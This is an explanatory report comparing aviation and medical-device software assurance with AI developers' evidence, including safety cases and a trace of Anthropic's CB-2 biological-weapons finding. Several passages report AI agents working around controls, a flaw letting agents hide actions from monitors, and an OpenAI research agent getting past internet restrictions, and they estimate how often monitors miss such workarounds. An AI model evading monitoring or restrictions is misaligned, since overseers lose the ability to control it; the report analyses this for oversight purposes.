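Test 1 runs the line, which is enough for level C. Tests 1 and 2 together produce both outcomes, which is enough for level B. Level A requires all four tests. Each test differs from the one before it in a single condition, and the horn changes every time. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with 2ⁿ to try every combination. With ten conditions, the minimum is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

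If the programmer left out the word "not", tests 1 and 2 would still pass, but in flight the horn would sound for a twentieth of a second and stop. Test 3 exposes the fault, as would TC-141, which a careful team would have written at any level. The level A measurement helps a team that forgot that test, because it shows that no test varied the silence button by itself.

When the measurement shows code that no test has run, the team has to find out why. For example, an untested line might switch the horn off in maintenance mode. The mode may be a proper feature that nobody tested, or one that engineers agreed on but never wrote down as a requirement. The line may also be left over from an older product, in which case the team should remove it, since a stray signal could silence the horn in flight. If the company sells the same program for another aircraft that needs the mode, the team can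 keep the line, provided it shows that the line cannot run on this aircraft.

The level A rule on untraceable machine code exists because a compiler can add instructions of its own, such as a check that a number is within range. A test that covers every line the programmer wrote may never exercise those instructions.

Code coverage cannot show that code is missing. If the team never considered a disconnection caused by a power failure, the program has no code to handle it, and coverage can still be 100%.

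### From hazard to test in a medical device

In a medical device, the chain usually starts with a hazard. An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, and a nurse who means to enter 5.0 might enter 50. The maker would list this tenfold overdose in its risk management file and choose a risk control, such as an upper rate limit for each drug. The software requirement would be that the pump must not start at a rate above the limit for the selected drug. The test would try rates just below, at and just above the limit.

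The FDA's 2023 software guidance recommends these links so that a reviewer can trace a hazard to the requirement that controls it and then to the test report. The reviewer can also start from a safety feature and find the hazard it addresses. The FDA sets no equivalent of the coverage criteria for levels A to C.

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, requires the maker to show both that a control works as designed and that it reduces the risk. An infusion pump may enforce its dose limits perfectly while nurses pick the wrong drug from a crowded menu and get the wrong limit. A trial with nurses could find that problem, but a test of the software against its requirement would not.

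### Tracing the CB-2 finding for Claude Opus 5.5

System cards do not come with trace data, so readers have to find the links between requirements and test results themselves. Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 5.5 lacks CB-2 capability is a fair example to trace, because the company has published much of the evidence. In its summary, Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for that model. The Mythos 5.1 card describes those weaknesses and the tests that revealed them.

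In that card, Anthropic also defines CB-2 in full. The threshold concerns a well-resourced team using the model in place of a world-leading specialist, from the design of a new weapon through to its use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) updates this threshold, so findings about older models may refer to a differently worded version.

| Link | What a reader can follow | Where the chain stops |
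|---|---|---|
| Claim to threshold | The full definition of CB-2 | Anthropic chose the definition and can change it |
| Threshold to tests | A table that matches each evaluation to known weapons, novel weapons or both | The table does not match tests to the separate stages that the definition covers |
| Tests to test items | The tasks, time limits, computing budgets and number of attempts | The biological sequences and the experts' scenarios are unpublished |
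| Test items to results | Charts of scores and a chart of each expert's ratings | The card has no transcripts and few of the experts' reasons |
| Results to finding | Four weaknesses: few new ideas, poor strategic judgment, misreported literature and overconfident estimates | Anthropic judged that these were disqualifying, and gave no rule for weighing them against the strengths |

Anthropic has good reasons to withhold some of this. Published test items could end up in the training data of later models, and some of the scenarios would be dangerous to publish. But an aircraft applicant's test procedures are usually unpublished too, and the FAA can still read them.

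The automated tests did not support the finding. In one, Anthropic and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics gave Mythos 5.1 RNA sequences with scores from an undisclosed experiment, then asked it to predict the scores of other sequences and design better ones. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. The model scored above the 75th percentile of that group on design and above the 90th on prediction. In the other test, it had to predict which altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly, and it did better than a basic use of a specialized protein model. Anthropic treats both tests as early indicators that are "necessary but insufficient". Low scores would have strongly supported the finding, but because the scores were high, it depended on the human evaluations.

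Experts tried to develop dangerous scenarios with the model's help and rated its usefulness from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. No expert has yet rated one of Anthropic's models at 4. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. That gap is large for a group of three, and a reader cannot tell whether it came from the scenarios, the way the chemists used the model or their standards.

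A planning exercise was less reassuring. Frontier Design Group, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also lists as an outside tester of the newer model, paired five biologists with experts in using language models and gave each team 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell which teams had plant-disease specialists, and the best team of generalists outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. The firm and Anthropic both concluded that generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise in this scenario, though specialists kept a modest edge. CB-2 is about replacing rare expertise, so this result counts somewhat against the finding, but the evidence is weak because it comes from five teams writing plans for a defensive task.

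It is also unclear which model version produced some of the results. Near the start of the section, Anthropic states that it ran all the evaluations on the final version of Mythos 5.1. A few pages later, it says that the experts generally used an earlier version without refusal training. It suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version and is therefore slightly less confident in the finding, though it saw similar weaknesses in the final model. In the horn example, the version number in the results row would show which version was tested.

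The finding for Opus 5.5 also relies on a series of comparisons. In *Claude Fable 5*, the June card for that model and Mythos 5, Anthropic called its CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Mythos 5.1 then showed modest gains over Mythos 5, and Opus 5.5 differed modestly from Mythos 5.1. As with a chain of 510(k) predicates, several modest gains can add up to a large one that no single comparison shows.

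*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees, on the public evidence, that the model probably does not cross CB-2, but objects that the decision depends on the subjective ratings of perhaps fewer than ten experts. It also estimates that the people who took the RNA test had two to ten times the resources the model had, so the model's scores may understate its ability. Checking either point further would require records that Anthropic has not published.

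### Why trained networks break the chain

A team that trains a neural network can write high-level requirements and record test results, but it has little to link the two. For example, engineers can require a camera system to read runway signs correctly, but they cannot write low-level requirements from which a programmer could work out the weights, because training sets the weights.

The code that runs a neural network is short and ordinary. It multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds up the results and passes them on. A team can trace this code and cover it fully with tests. But processing a single image runs nearly all of it, so one test can bring coverage close to 100% even if a sign-reading network misreads every sign.

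Even a small network with five inputs, five hidden layers of 50 nodes each and five outputs has 10,755 learned parameters. None of them traces to its own requirement, so all of them would count as extraneous code under the ordinary rule.

Testers could measure coverage of nodes instead of statements. In a common design, each of the 250 hidden nodes is either on or off for a given input, and a modest set of inputs may switch every node both ways. But the network's output depends on which nodes are on together, and real inputs can produce far too many of the 2²⁵⁰ conceivable combinations to test. Node coverage would also miss unrequested behavior. An unrequested feature in the horn program has its own lines of code, which stand out when no test runs them, but in a network the same weights produce both wanted and unwanted behavior.

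Zietsman attributes the problem largely to randomness, since a model may give different answers to the same input. The web page of EUROCAE's WG-114, a working group on AI in aviation, also refers to the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI systems. This fits chatbots, which usually choose their words partly at random. But an aircraft network with fixed weights can be built to always give the same output for the same input, and it would still have no low-level requirements.

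For systems such as chatbots, Zietsman suggests applying traceability to the written instructions instead of the model. A system prompt is a fixed text, so an operator could link each instruction in it to a way of checking that the model complies, which would expose untested instructions. However, a model can follow an instruction in every test and ignore it in a later conversation. Zietsman is also promoting his own framework for grading such documents, and his claim that no regulator requires anything similar comes from his own survey.

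### Networks with a table of right answers

Some networks do have a complete specification. New collision-avoidance systems for aircraft work from a table that gives the best maneuver for each combination of positions and speeds. The full table takes hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory, so researchers have trained small networks to imitate the table.

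In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) tested a way to safely replace a lookup table with a neural network. They compared the network's answer with the table at every entry and stored the correct answer wherever the network was wrong. In use, the system checks these stored corrections first and runs the network only if it finds no match. The best networks were right for at least 97% of entries, and the combined system for horizontal maneuvers was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table.

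Each entry in the table works as a low-level requirement, and the engineers test every one. The guarantee covers only the points in the table, but real aircraft also fly between them. Christensen and colleagues also worked with simplified systems, whose tables are up to 10,000 times smaller than those of the full versions. The method would not work for a general-purpose language model, because there is no table of correct answers to compare it with.

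### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants applicants to fill the gap in the chain with evidence about data and training, which it calls learning assurance. Applicants first define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system has to work. From this they derive requirements for the data, then show that the data meet them, train the model, and verify the model against its own requirements. Engineers usually draw software development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA's version is a W because it adds training and the checks on it in the middle.

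A hypothetical domain for the runway-sign reader might include three kinds of lighting, four kinds of weather and five distances, or 60 combinations. A reviewer could count the images for each combination, and one with no images would be much like a line of code that no test has run. If the team had no images of signs in heavy rain at dusk, it would have to collect some or tell pilots not to use the system in those conditions.

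Filling all 60 boxes is weaker evidence than covering all the code. If the team took its pictures at three airports, the network may have learned to recognize those airports instead of reading the signs. EASA therefore also asks for numerical limits on how much worse the model may do on new data, and for evidence that its behavior stays stable across the whole domain, including unusual cases. In a 2026 paper for aviation regulators, EASA added controls on how people collect, select and label the data, and a clear link to the safety assessment.

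Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have made machine learning fit the conventional process only up to level C, for selected uses such as reading runway signs. Higher levels need methods made for AI, and no single method has been enough.

EASA's requirements are still mostly proposals. The second issue of its concept paper covers AI that assists people or works with them. A third issue, out for comment, adds more techniques and "advanced automation", where the person in charge may be elsewhere or absent. Concept papers are guidance, so EASA is also writing rules, based on the second issue and designed to meet the European Union's AI Act. The first formal proposal, which sets out a general framework, opened for comment in November 2025, as Bailey reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework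 to particular areas of aviation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA wants the assurance requirements to depend on how much authority the AI has, as well as on the effect of a failure.

### The draft industry standard

Applicants will also need an industry standard for machine learning, as they have DO-178C for ordinary software. In 2019, EUROCAE and SAE International, the engineering society that publishes ARP 4754, set up a joint committee to write one. The committee began with *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), which examined whether existing standards could work for machine learning. It published a taxonomy in December 2024. Its main document will be called ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE.

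According to Zietsman, the draft changes what applicants have to trace. They would show that they have described the operating conditions completely, instead of showing that the requirements are complete. They would trace the model to its data and training instead of code to requirements, and would give statistical limits on performance instead of showing that the program always behaves as specified. The rule of three would apply to those limits too.

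The committee finished its seventh draft in 2025, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products' development and certification*. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited anyone to comment on the draft until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date in slides for a meeting with the FAA, but EUROCAE's working-group page gives December 31, 2026. Zietsman also gives December and describes the standard as still in development. A vendor that now claims to comply with ARP6983 is therefore most likely referring to a draft.

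### The FDA's draft guidance on AI

The FDA already reviews devices that contain trained models, and makers trace these devices' hazards and requirements as they would for any other software. Under the FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), makers would also explain where the data came from, who labeled it and how well it represents the patients who will use the device. They would keep the test data separate from the development data and report results for relevant groups of patients as well as the overall score.

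This would help a reviewer trace a claim about accuracy. If a maker claimed that its software detects a certain tumor in 95% of cases, the reviewer could check which patients were in the test, whether the same hospitals had supplied the training data, and who decided which patients really had the tumor. The draft also includes an example model card that a maker could use to explain the device to the public. Such a card would resemble those AI developers publish, but the FDA would have the evidence behind it.

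A July 2026 copy of the draft still carries the label "Not for implementation". The FDA put the final version on the "B-list" of its guidance plans for the 2026 fiscal year, for documents it will publish if it has the resources. It has moved faster on a narrower subject. In August 2025 it issued *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) as final guidance for makers that want to agree in advance on later changes to a model.

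### Whether the requirements were right

Every link in a trace can be correct even when the requirement at the top is wrong, as the 737 MAX crashes showed. SYS-12 covers the autopilot disengaging, but part of an autopilot can disengage while the rest keeps working. If the part that banks the aircraft disengaged, the software would still register the autopilot as engaged and the horn would not sound, yet every test would pass with complete coverage. Something similar contributed to the crash of Aeroflot Flight 593 in 1994. The autopilot stopped controlling the ailerons, only a light indicated the change, and the crew did not notice it in time.

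Tracing helps aircraft engineers see what each requirement leads to, but it cannot supply a requirement that nobody thought of. Engineers therefore review the requirements separately. They check whether the high-level requirements are accurate and consistent, and whether the system requirements describe what the aircraft needs. This review depends on people who know how pilots behave and how equipment fails.

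A developer's threshold can be wrong in the same way. Anthropic based its CB-2 threshold on scarce specialists because it regards their scarcity as the main barrier to new chemical and biological weapons. If several generalists with a good AI assistant could together do a specialist's work, or if access to materials and laboratory skill matters more, Anthropic's tests could measure the wrong thing even if it published every test item and transcript.

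## Safety cases as a way to link claims to evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The applicant has to explain why the evidence supports that conclusion. Under DO-178C, an applicant who meets all 71 level A objectives does not have to explain why meeting them makes the software safe, because the committee behind the standard already made that judgment.

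Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, stress that the writer of a safety case has to argue about outcomes. The main claim can't be that the developer followed the standard or used the best available tests, because both can be true of a dangerous product. The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the writer has to persuade them otherwise.

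### The parts of a safety case

Engineers usually arrange a safety case as a tree. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common scheme with three elements. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a test result, an analysis or a record from service. An argument is the reason the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, is enough to support the claim above it.

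A small safety case for the autopilot horn might look like this:

| Part | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | On two-pilot airline flights, the crew will take over in time whenever the autopilot stops flying the aircraft | The three sub-claims below |
| Sub-claim 1 | The horn sounds whenever the autopilot stops flying the aircraft | TC-140, TC-141 and the coverage records |
| Sub-claim 2 | Pilots hear the horn and know what it means | Simulator trials with airline crews |
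| Sub-claim 3 | Pilots who react to the horn have enough time to recover | Measurements of how fast the aircraft leaves its path |

The argument is that a crew will take over in time if it learns of the problem, understands it and has time to act. The evidence for sub-claim 1 is too narrow because both tests disengage the whole autopilot, while the claim also covers the partial disengagement that caught the crew of Flight 593 unaware. The trace from SYS-12 to its tests had no such mismatch because the requirement was as narrow as the tests. A reviewer of the safety case has a better chance of spotting this gap, unless the writer words the claim as narrowly as SYS-12.

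Engineers call a doubt that could overturn part of the argument a defeater. *Eliminative Argumentation* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2015) distinguishes defeaters by what they attack. If a crew in the simulator missed the horn, that would contradict sub-claim 2 directly. If the test bench had been running an old version of the software, the results would be worthless as evidence. Accurate trials could still prove little if the crews knew that the autopilot was about to fail. In this approach, engineers gain confidence by finding and answering such doubts, so more successful trials with forewarned crews would add almost nothing.

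### Nuclear plants, oil platforms and military aircraft

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a University of York paper by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026). Eight years earlier, a reactor fire at Windscale had released radioactive material over northern England. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen recommended safety cases for the North Sea as well. Regulations made them compulsory for offshore installations in 1992.

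Under the older approach, regulators gave companies design rules. Buhl and colleagues explain that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question this approach, because a company could follow every rule without considering what might go wrong at its own plant. Under the newer approach, the law sets a goal and the company has to show how it will meet that goal.

British law generally expects the company to reduce a risk until the effort and expense of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so the company does not have to show that the risk is zero. Engineers call the remaining risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. They track each danger in a hazard log and revise the safety case from the start of development until the system goes out of service.

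The Ministry of Defence adopted the method for its own equipment, and AI researchers still cite the ministry's 2007 definition of a safety case. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses standard shapes for the claims, reasoning and evidence in the tree.

### The Nimrod Review

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely leaked into a bay containing a very hot air pipe. The Nimrod had a safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team prepared between 2001 and 2005, with the defense company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

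Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the government's investigation, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% without a risk classification, and had not made this clear to its customer. The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

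Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that their writers would look for danger instead of setting out to prove safety. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand, and written by the people who run the equipment, not by outside consultants. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them.

### A system-card figure as a safety case

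Anthropic's figure for how often Mythos 5.1 worked around controls was fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, which are single responses from the model. Suppose a defense ministry read that figure and wanted to let the model order spare parts for a depot. Its safety case might start like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim: the model is safe enough to order parts for the depot | The four sub-claims below | A serious hazard that none of them covers, such as a forged delivery note |
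| The model works around a control in fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions | Anthropic's monitoring | The monitor misses some cases |
| It will behave at the depot as it did at Anthropic | None yet | The depot has different tasks, tools and permissions |
| The depot will run the same model with the same safeguards | Version records from the vendor | The vendor changes the model or a filter |
| Staff will catch a bad order before it does harm | A trial of the depot's approval process | Staff approve orders out of habit |

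The reported figure supports only the first sub-claim. Anthropic made no claim about depots, so this is not an error in its card, but the ministry would need evidence for the other three sub-claims before it could rely on the figure.

The first sub-claim is also harder to use than it looks, because the model may need many completions to finish one job. If an order takes 200 completions, and each has a 0.01% chance of a workaround, the chance of at least one is:

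1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

At 500 orders a day, that would be about ten orders with a workaround. If the monitor caught only half the cases, the true rate would be 0.02% per completion, or almost 20 orders a day. These are upper estimates, because Anthropic reported "fewer than" 0.01%. Workarounds may also cluster in a few difficult jobs, in which case fewer orders would be affected. The ministry could check this by asking for the rate per job.

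Monitors can miss what agents do. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

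### Proposals for general-purpose AI

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) gave an early account of how an AI developer could argue that its model will not cause a catastrophe. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause one, that controls around the model would prevent it, or that the model is capable of causing one but can be trusted not to. For very advanced systems, the developer might instead rely on the judgment of another AI system that has earned trust. Anthropic's CB-2 finding is an argument from inability. Mythos 5.1 has crossed CB-1, so at that level Anthropic has to argue that its safeguards work.

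Buhl and colleagues sketched what an argument from inability would need. In their example, the developer has to show that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone would take 30 million years of operation without such an event. The developer therefore argues that the model lacks the necessary abilities, and supports this with capability tests, expert advice on where to set the limits, and reports from outside attackers.

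The example also has an expiry condition. The developer allows for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. Once the model exceeds that allowance, the developer must write a new safety case. Buhl and colleagues offered the example as an illustration and did not claim that such a case would be sound.

In a safety case, developers would also have to defend their thresholds. They would have to show both that a model is below CB-2 and that models below CB-2 are safe enough to release. Anthropic would have to defend its view that scarce expertise is the main barrier to new biological weapons.

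Ibrahim Habli, who co-wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and his York colleagues proposed a broader method in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The writer of a safety case weighs safety alongside concerns such as privacy and fairness (balanced), connects the technical evidence to its social and ethical setting (integrated), and follows established safety practice (grounded). The method builds on York's earlier work on machine learning components and autonomous systems, and also covers the unexpected abilities of general-purpose models. For the depot, the writer would have to consider the clerks and the mechanics waiting for parts as well as the model.

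Lee and colleagues, most of them at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, offer reusable templates for problems that aircraft engineers rarely face. One is the lack of a right answer to check a system against. Their case study is an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts, where nobody has a list of correct scores. In such cases a writer can argue that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. As with a 510(k), the weakness of this argument is that nobody may ever have shown that the older process was good enough.

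### OpenAI's statement on training

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of its research agents got around internet restrictions. On September 28, the company wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Ideally, OpenAI wrote, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but it called that goal "an aspirational north star". It doubted that developers could yet match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behavior emerges at each level of capability.

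*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the most detailed account of the internal checks. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent with an independent estimate of the risk, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, staff must start the procedure for pausing every affected run.

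These rules address some of what went wrong with the Nimrod, where nobody had the job of arguing that the aircraft was dangerous. But the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports, and not use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

Thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would make a sufficient case for very advanced AI. He worried about relying on a list of known risks, and he wanted OpenAI to count attempted misbehavior as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. Most of the guidelines are good practices, such as reviewing training data and testing the company's own security by attacking it, but a developer could follow them all and still have to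 explain why they are enough.

OpenAI resumed training on October 1, three days after the statement. According to The Straits Times, it had blocked internet access and fixed flaws that its own agents found when they tried to break out. It is unclear whether anyone had completed a safety case by then. On November 18, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had "introduced new processes such as safety cases".

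### What developers have published

No developer appears to have published a complete safety case for a model it has released. Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* in 2024, but these were hypothetical arguments about future models. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have published templates and sketches, including a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained how tests of a model's ability to evade oversight could support an argument that the model is safe because it lacks that ability.

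Anthropic has come closest to a safety case with its risk reports. In its 2025 safety policy, it promised to write an "affirmative case" about the risks from models with misaligned goals, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025). In October 2025, it published a *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, arguing from claims about its models' goals and abilities and the company's monitoring that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. The report is much more like a safety case than a system card, because readers can disagree with a particular step in the argument. However, it covers only Anthropic's own exposure to one type of risk, so a ministry would still have to make the argument for its depot.

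### The York criticism and the replies

Feakins and colleagues argue that people working on frontier AI have borrowed the term "safety case" without the method. Researchers often justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in dangerous industries, but the York team argues that this reasoning fails if the researchers don't also use those industries' techniques.

One criticism of many AI safety case proposals is that they start too late. The developer tests the finished model, finds no dangerous ability and argues that the model is safe to deploy. Engine makers also test finished engines, but they rely on years of design decisions that made a failure less likely. An AI developer using the full safety case method would record, for example, how it chose the training data to limit the model's knowledge of weapons, and would keep updating the argument until it retired the model.

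The York team also finds mistakes of technique. The cyberattack template links the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of attack directly to evidence, without the argument that should join them. Clymer and colleagues suggested turning good arguments into fixed standards, although regulators adopted safety cases to get away from fixed rules. The York team also criticizes their advice to review "risk cases" alongside safety cases, since risk cases began as a replacement for safety cases. This last objection is weaker, because Clymer and colleagues wanted a second document arguing that the system is too dangerous, which is closer to OpenAI's dissent than to Haddon-Cave's renamed safety case.

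Buhl and colleagues anticipated part of the complaint about timing. Although their main example was deployment, they noted that safety cases could also inform decisions about training and that in some industries work on them begins before development. OpenAI has since applied the idea to training, but it has not yet published the single argument covering both training and deployment that Feakins and colleagues want.

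Another reply is that the older method does not fit. Lee and colleagues point out that classical safety cases depend on a detailed specification and well-understood parts, while developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. Feakins and colleagues accept that some mathematical techniques will not transfer. But developers can keep a hazard log, or name the person who accepts a remaining risk, without understanding a model's weights. The York team's example covers deceptive models and help with weapons, and draws its evidence from published research rather than one product's records. It illustrates the structure well, but a buyer cannot use it to judge whether any current model would pass.

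A more basic objection, made by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, is that safety cases are bad for developers' thinking. He thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long warned that people asked to prove a system safe will look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. The method does call for that, but the Nimrod's engineers were supposed to do the same and instead assumed the aircraft was safe. A better answer seems to be a dissent written by someone with time, access and no stake in the release.

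Buhl and colleagues found little empirical research on whether safety cases make systems safer, though most practitioners consider them effective.

### Which gaps a safety case would fill

A safety case would show how a system card's test results support its conclusions. Anthropic, for example, would have to explain why the four weaknesses it found in Mythos 5.1 were enough to rule out CB-2, and address the crop-disease result as a defeater (a reason to doubt that conclusion). It would also have to specify a use and a setting, so a ministry would not have to guess whether a figure from Anthropic's offices applies to its depot.

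A safety case would not improve the evidence itself. If a model recognizes its tests, a perfect score is still weak evidence when cited to support a sub-claim, and a well-organized argument may make it more persuasive than it should be. The writer also cannot answer a doubt that nobody has raised, and a customer may not learn of the doubts that remain, as happened when BAE Systems did not make clear how many of the Nimrod's hazards it had left open. A defense ministry would need a security case as well, which deals with deliberate attack. Feakins and colleagues note that engineers have traditionally kept security cases separate from safety cases.

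A safety case also depends on the system staying the same. Lee and colleagues warn that an organization using another company's model may not control when that model changes, or even be told about it. The depot's safety case could be sound when the ministry accepts it and out of date a week later because of an update the vendor considers minor.

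## Configuration control and changes after approval

An applicant for approval of aircraft software has to identify the exact program it tested and show that the same program goes into the aircraft. If it later changes the program, it has to determine which earlier test results still apply. Engineers call this configuration control, and medical-device makers follow similar rules. AI developers publish less about the versions they test and release, and replace those versions much more often.

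### Identifying the exact program

The Software Configuration Index for the autopilot horn would begin with a part number and the version, 4.2. DO-178C also expects the supplier to list each source file by version, the related requirements and test records, and the instructions for building the program. Another entry gives a data integrity check, a number calculated from the program's contents. If a faulty cable corrupts the program during loading, the number calculated from the loaded copy won't match the one in the index.

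The companion index covers the build environment, including the operating system and the compiler's version and settings. A newer compiler can produce different machine code from the same source file, so rebuilding version 4.2 with one might create a program that nobody had tested. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2011), an order written for DO-178B, included a chapter on controlling this environment and judging how representative it is.

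At set points, the team freezes a group of approved records as a baseline. For example, after the team has reviewed the horn's high-level requirements, nobody may change them unless the change is recorded and approved. Each later version starts from a baseline, so a reviewer can see exactly what changed. The supplier also archives everything it would need to rebuild the program, because an aircraft may stay in service for decades.

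Anyone who finds a fault in the program, its documents or the way the team worked writes a problem report. The report identifies the affected item and version, describes the fault and records what the team did about it. A supplier can apply for approval with some reports still open if it discloses them and explains why they are safe to leave open. For example, it might leave open a report that the horn sounds briefly when a mechanic switches on the power, because this happens only on the ground.

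Configuration control continues after delivery. The FAA expects mechanics to be able to verify the part number of software they load onto an aircraft. It also expects safeguards against corrupted or partial loading, and against someone accidentally starting the loading function in flight.

### Deciding what to test again

When a supplier modifies approved software, the FAA expects a change impact analysis. Engineers determine what the change affects and which checks they must repeat, then summarize the results in the plan or the final summary.

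Suppose in version 4.3 the horn program checks the autopilot every 100 milliseconds instead of every 50, to free up processor time. The trace links lead from the changed requirement, LLR-87, to tests TC-140 and TC-141, so the engineers would repeat both. The horn should still start within the required 200 milliseconds.

But suppose the autopilot's disengagement signal lasts only 60 milliseconds. A program that checks every 50 milliseconds always detects the signal, but one that checks every 100 milliseconds misses it 40% of the time, and the horn doesn't sound. TC-140 would still pass six times out of ten, so repeating it once would probably not reveal the fault. An engineer who traced the signal from the autopilot into the program would find the fault without running a test.

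The analysis also affects how closely the FAA reviews the change. Under federal regulations, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. An applicant can get approval for a minor change through a method the FAA has accepted, before submitting any data. If the applicant wrongly classifies a major change as minor, FAA engineers may never examine the evidence. The agency's 2011 guidelines had a separate chapter on overseeing these analyses.

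### Changing a device after clearance

In a premarket submission, a device maker lists each software version it tested, with the date and the changes since the previous one, and ends the list with the version it will sell. If that version differs from the one it tested, the FDA expects the maker to describe the differences and assess whether they could affect safety or effectiveness. The maker also accounts for unresolved defects, much as an aircraft supplier does for open problem reports.

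After clearance, the maker must file a new 510(k) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use. FDA guidance from 2017 breaks this test into questions for software:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, the maker does not need a new 510(k).
2. Does it only bring the device back to the specification the FDA cleared? If so, the maker does not need one either.
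3. Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm, or call for a new or different control on such a risk? If so, the maker generally needs one.
4. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance that are directly tied to the intended use? If so, the maker generally needs one.

Fixing a crash in the infusion pump's software would usually fall under the second question, and raising the pump's upper dose limit for a drug would fall under the third. If the maker concludes that it does not need a new 510(k), it records its reasoning in its own files and sells the updated device. The FDA may not see that reasoning until an investigator asks for it, so this part of the system depends on the maker's judgment. However, the guidance tells makers to compare the changed device with the version the FDA most recently cleared. A maker therefore cannot compare each new version only with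 the one before it, as Anthropic did when it compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.

### Agreeing on updates in advance

A company that retrains its model every few months could have to file a new submission each time. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve or clear a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The company can then make the changes described in the plan without filing again.

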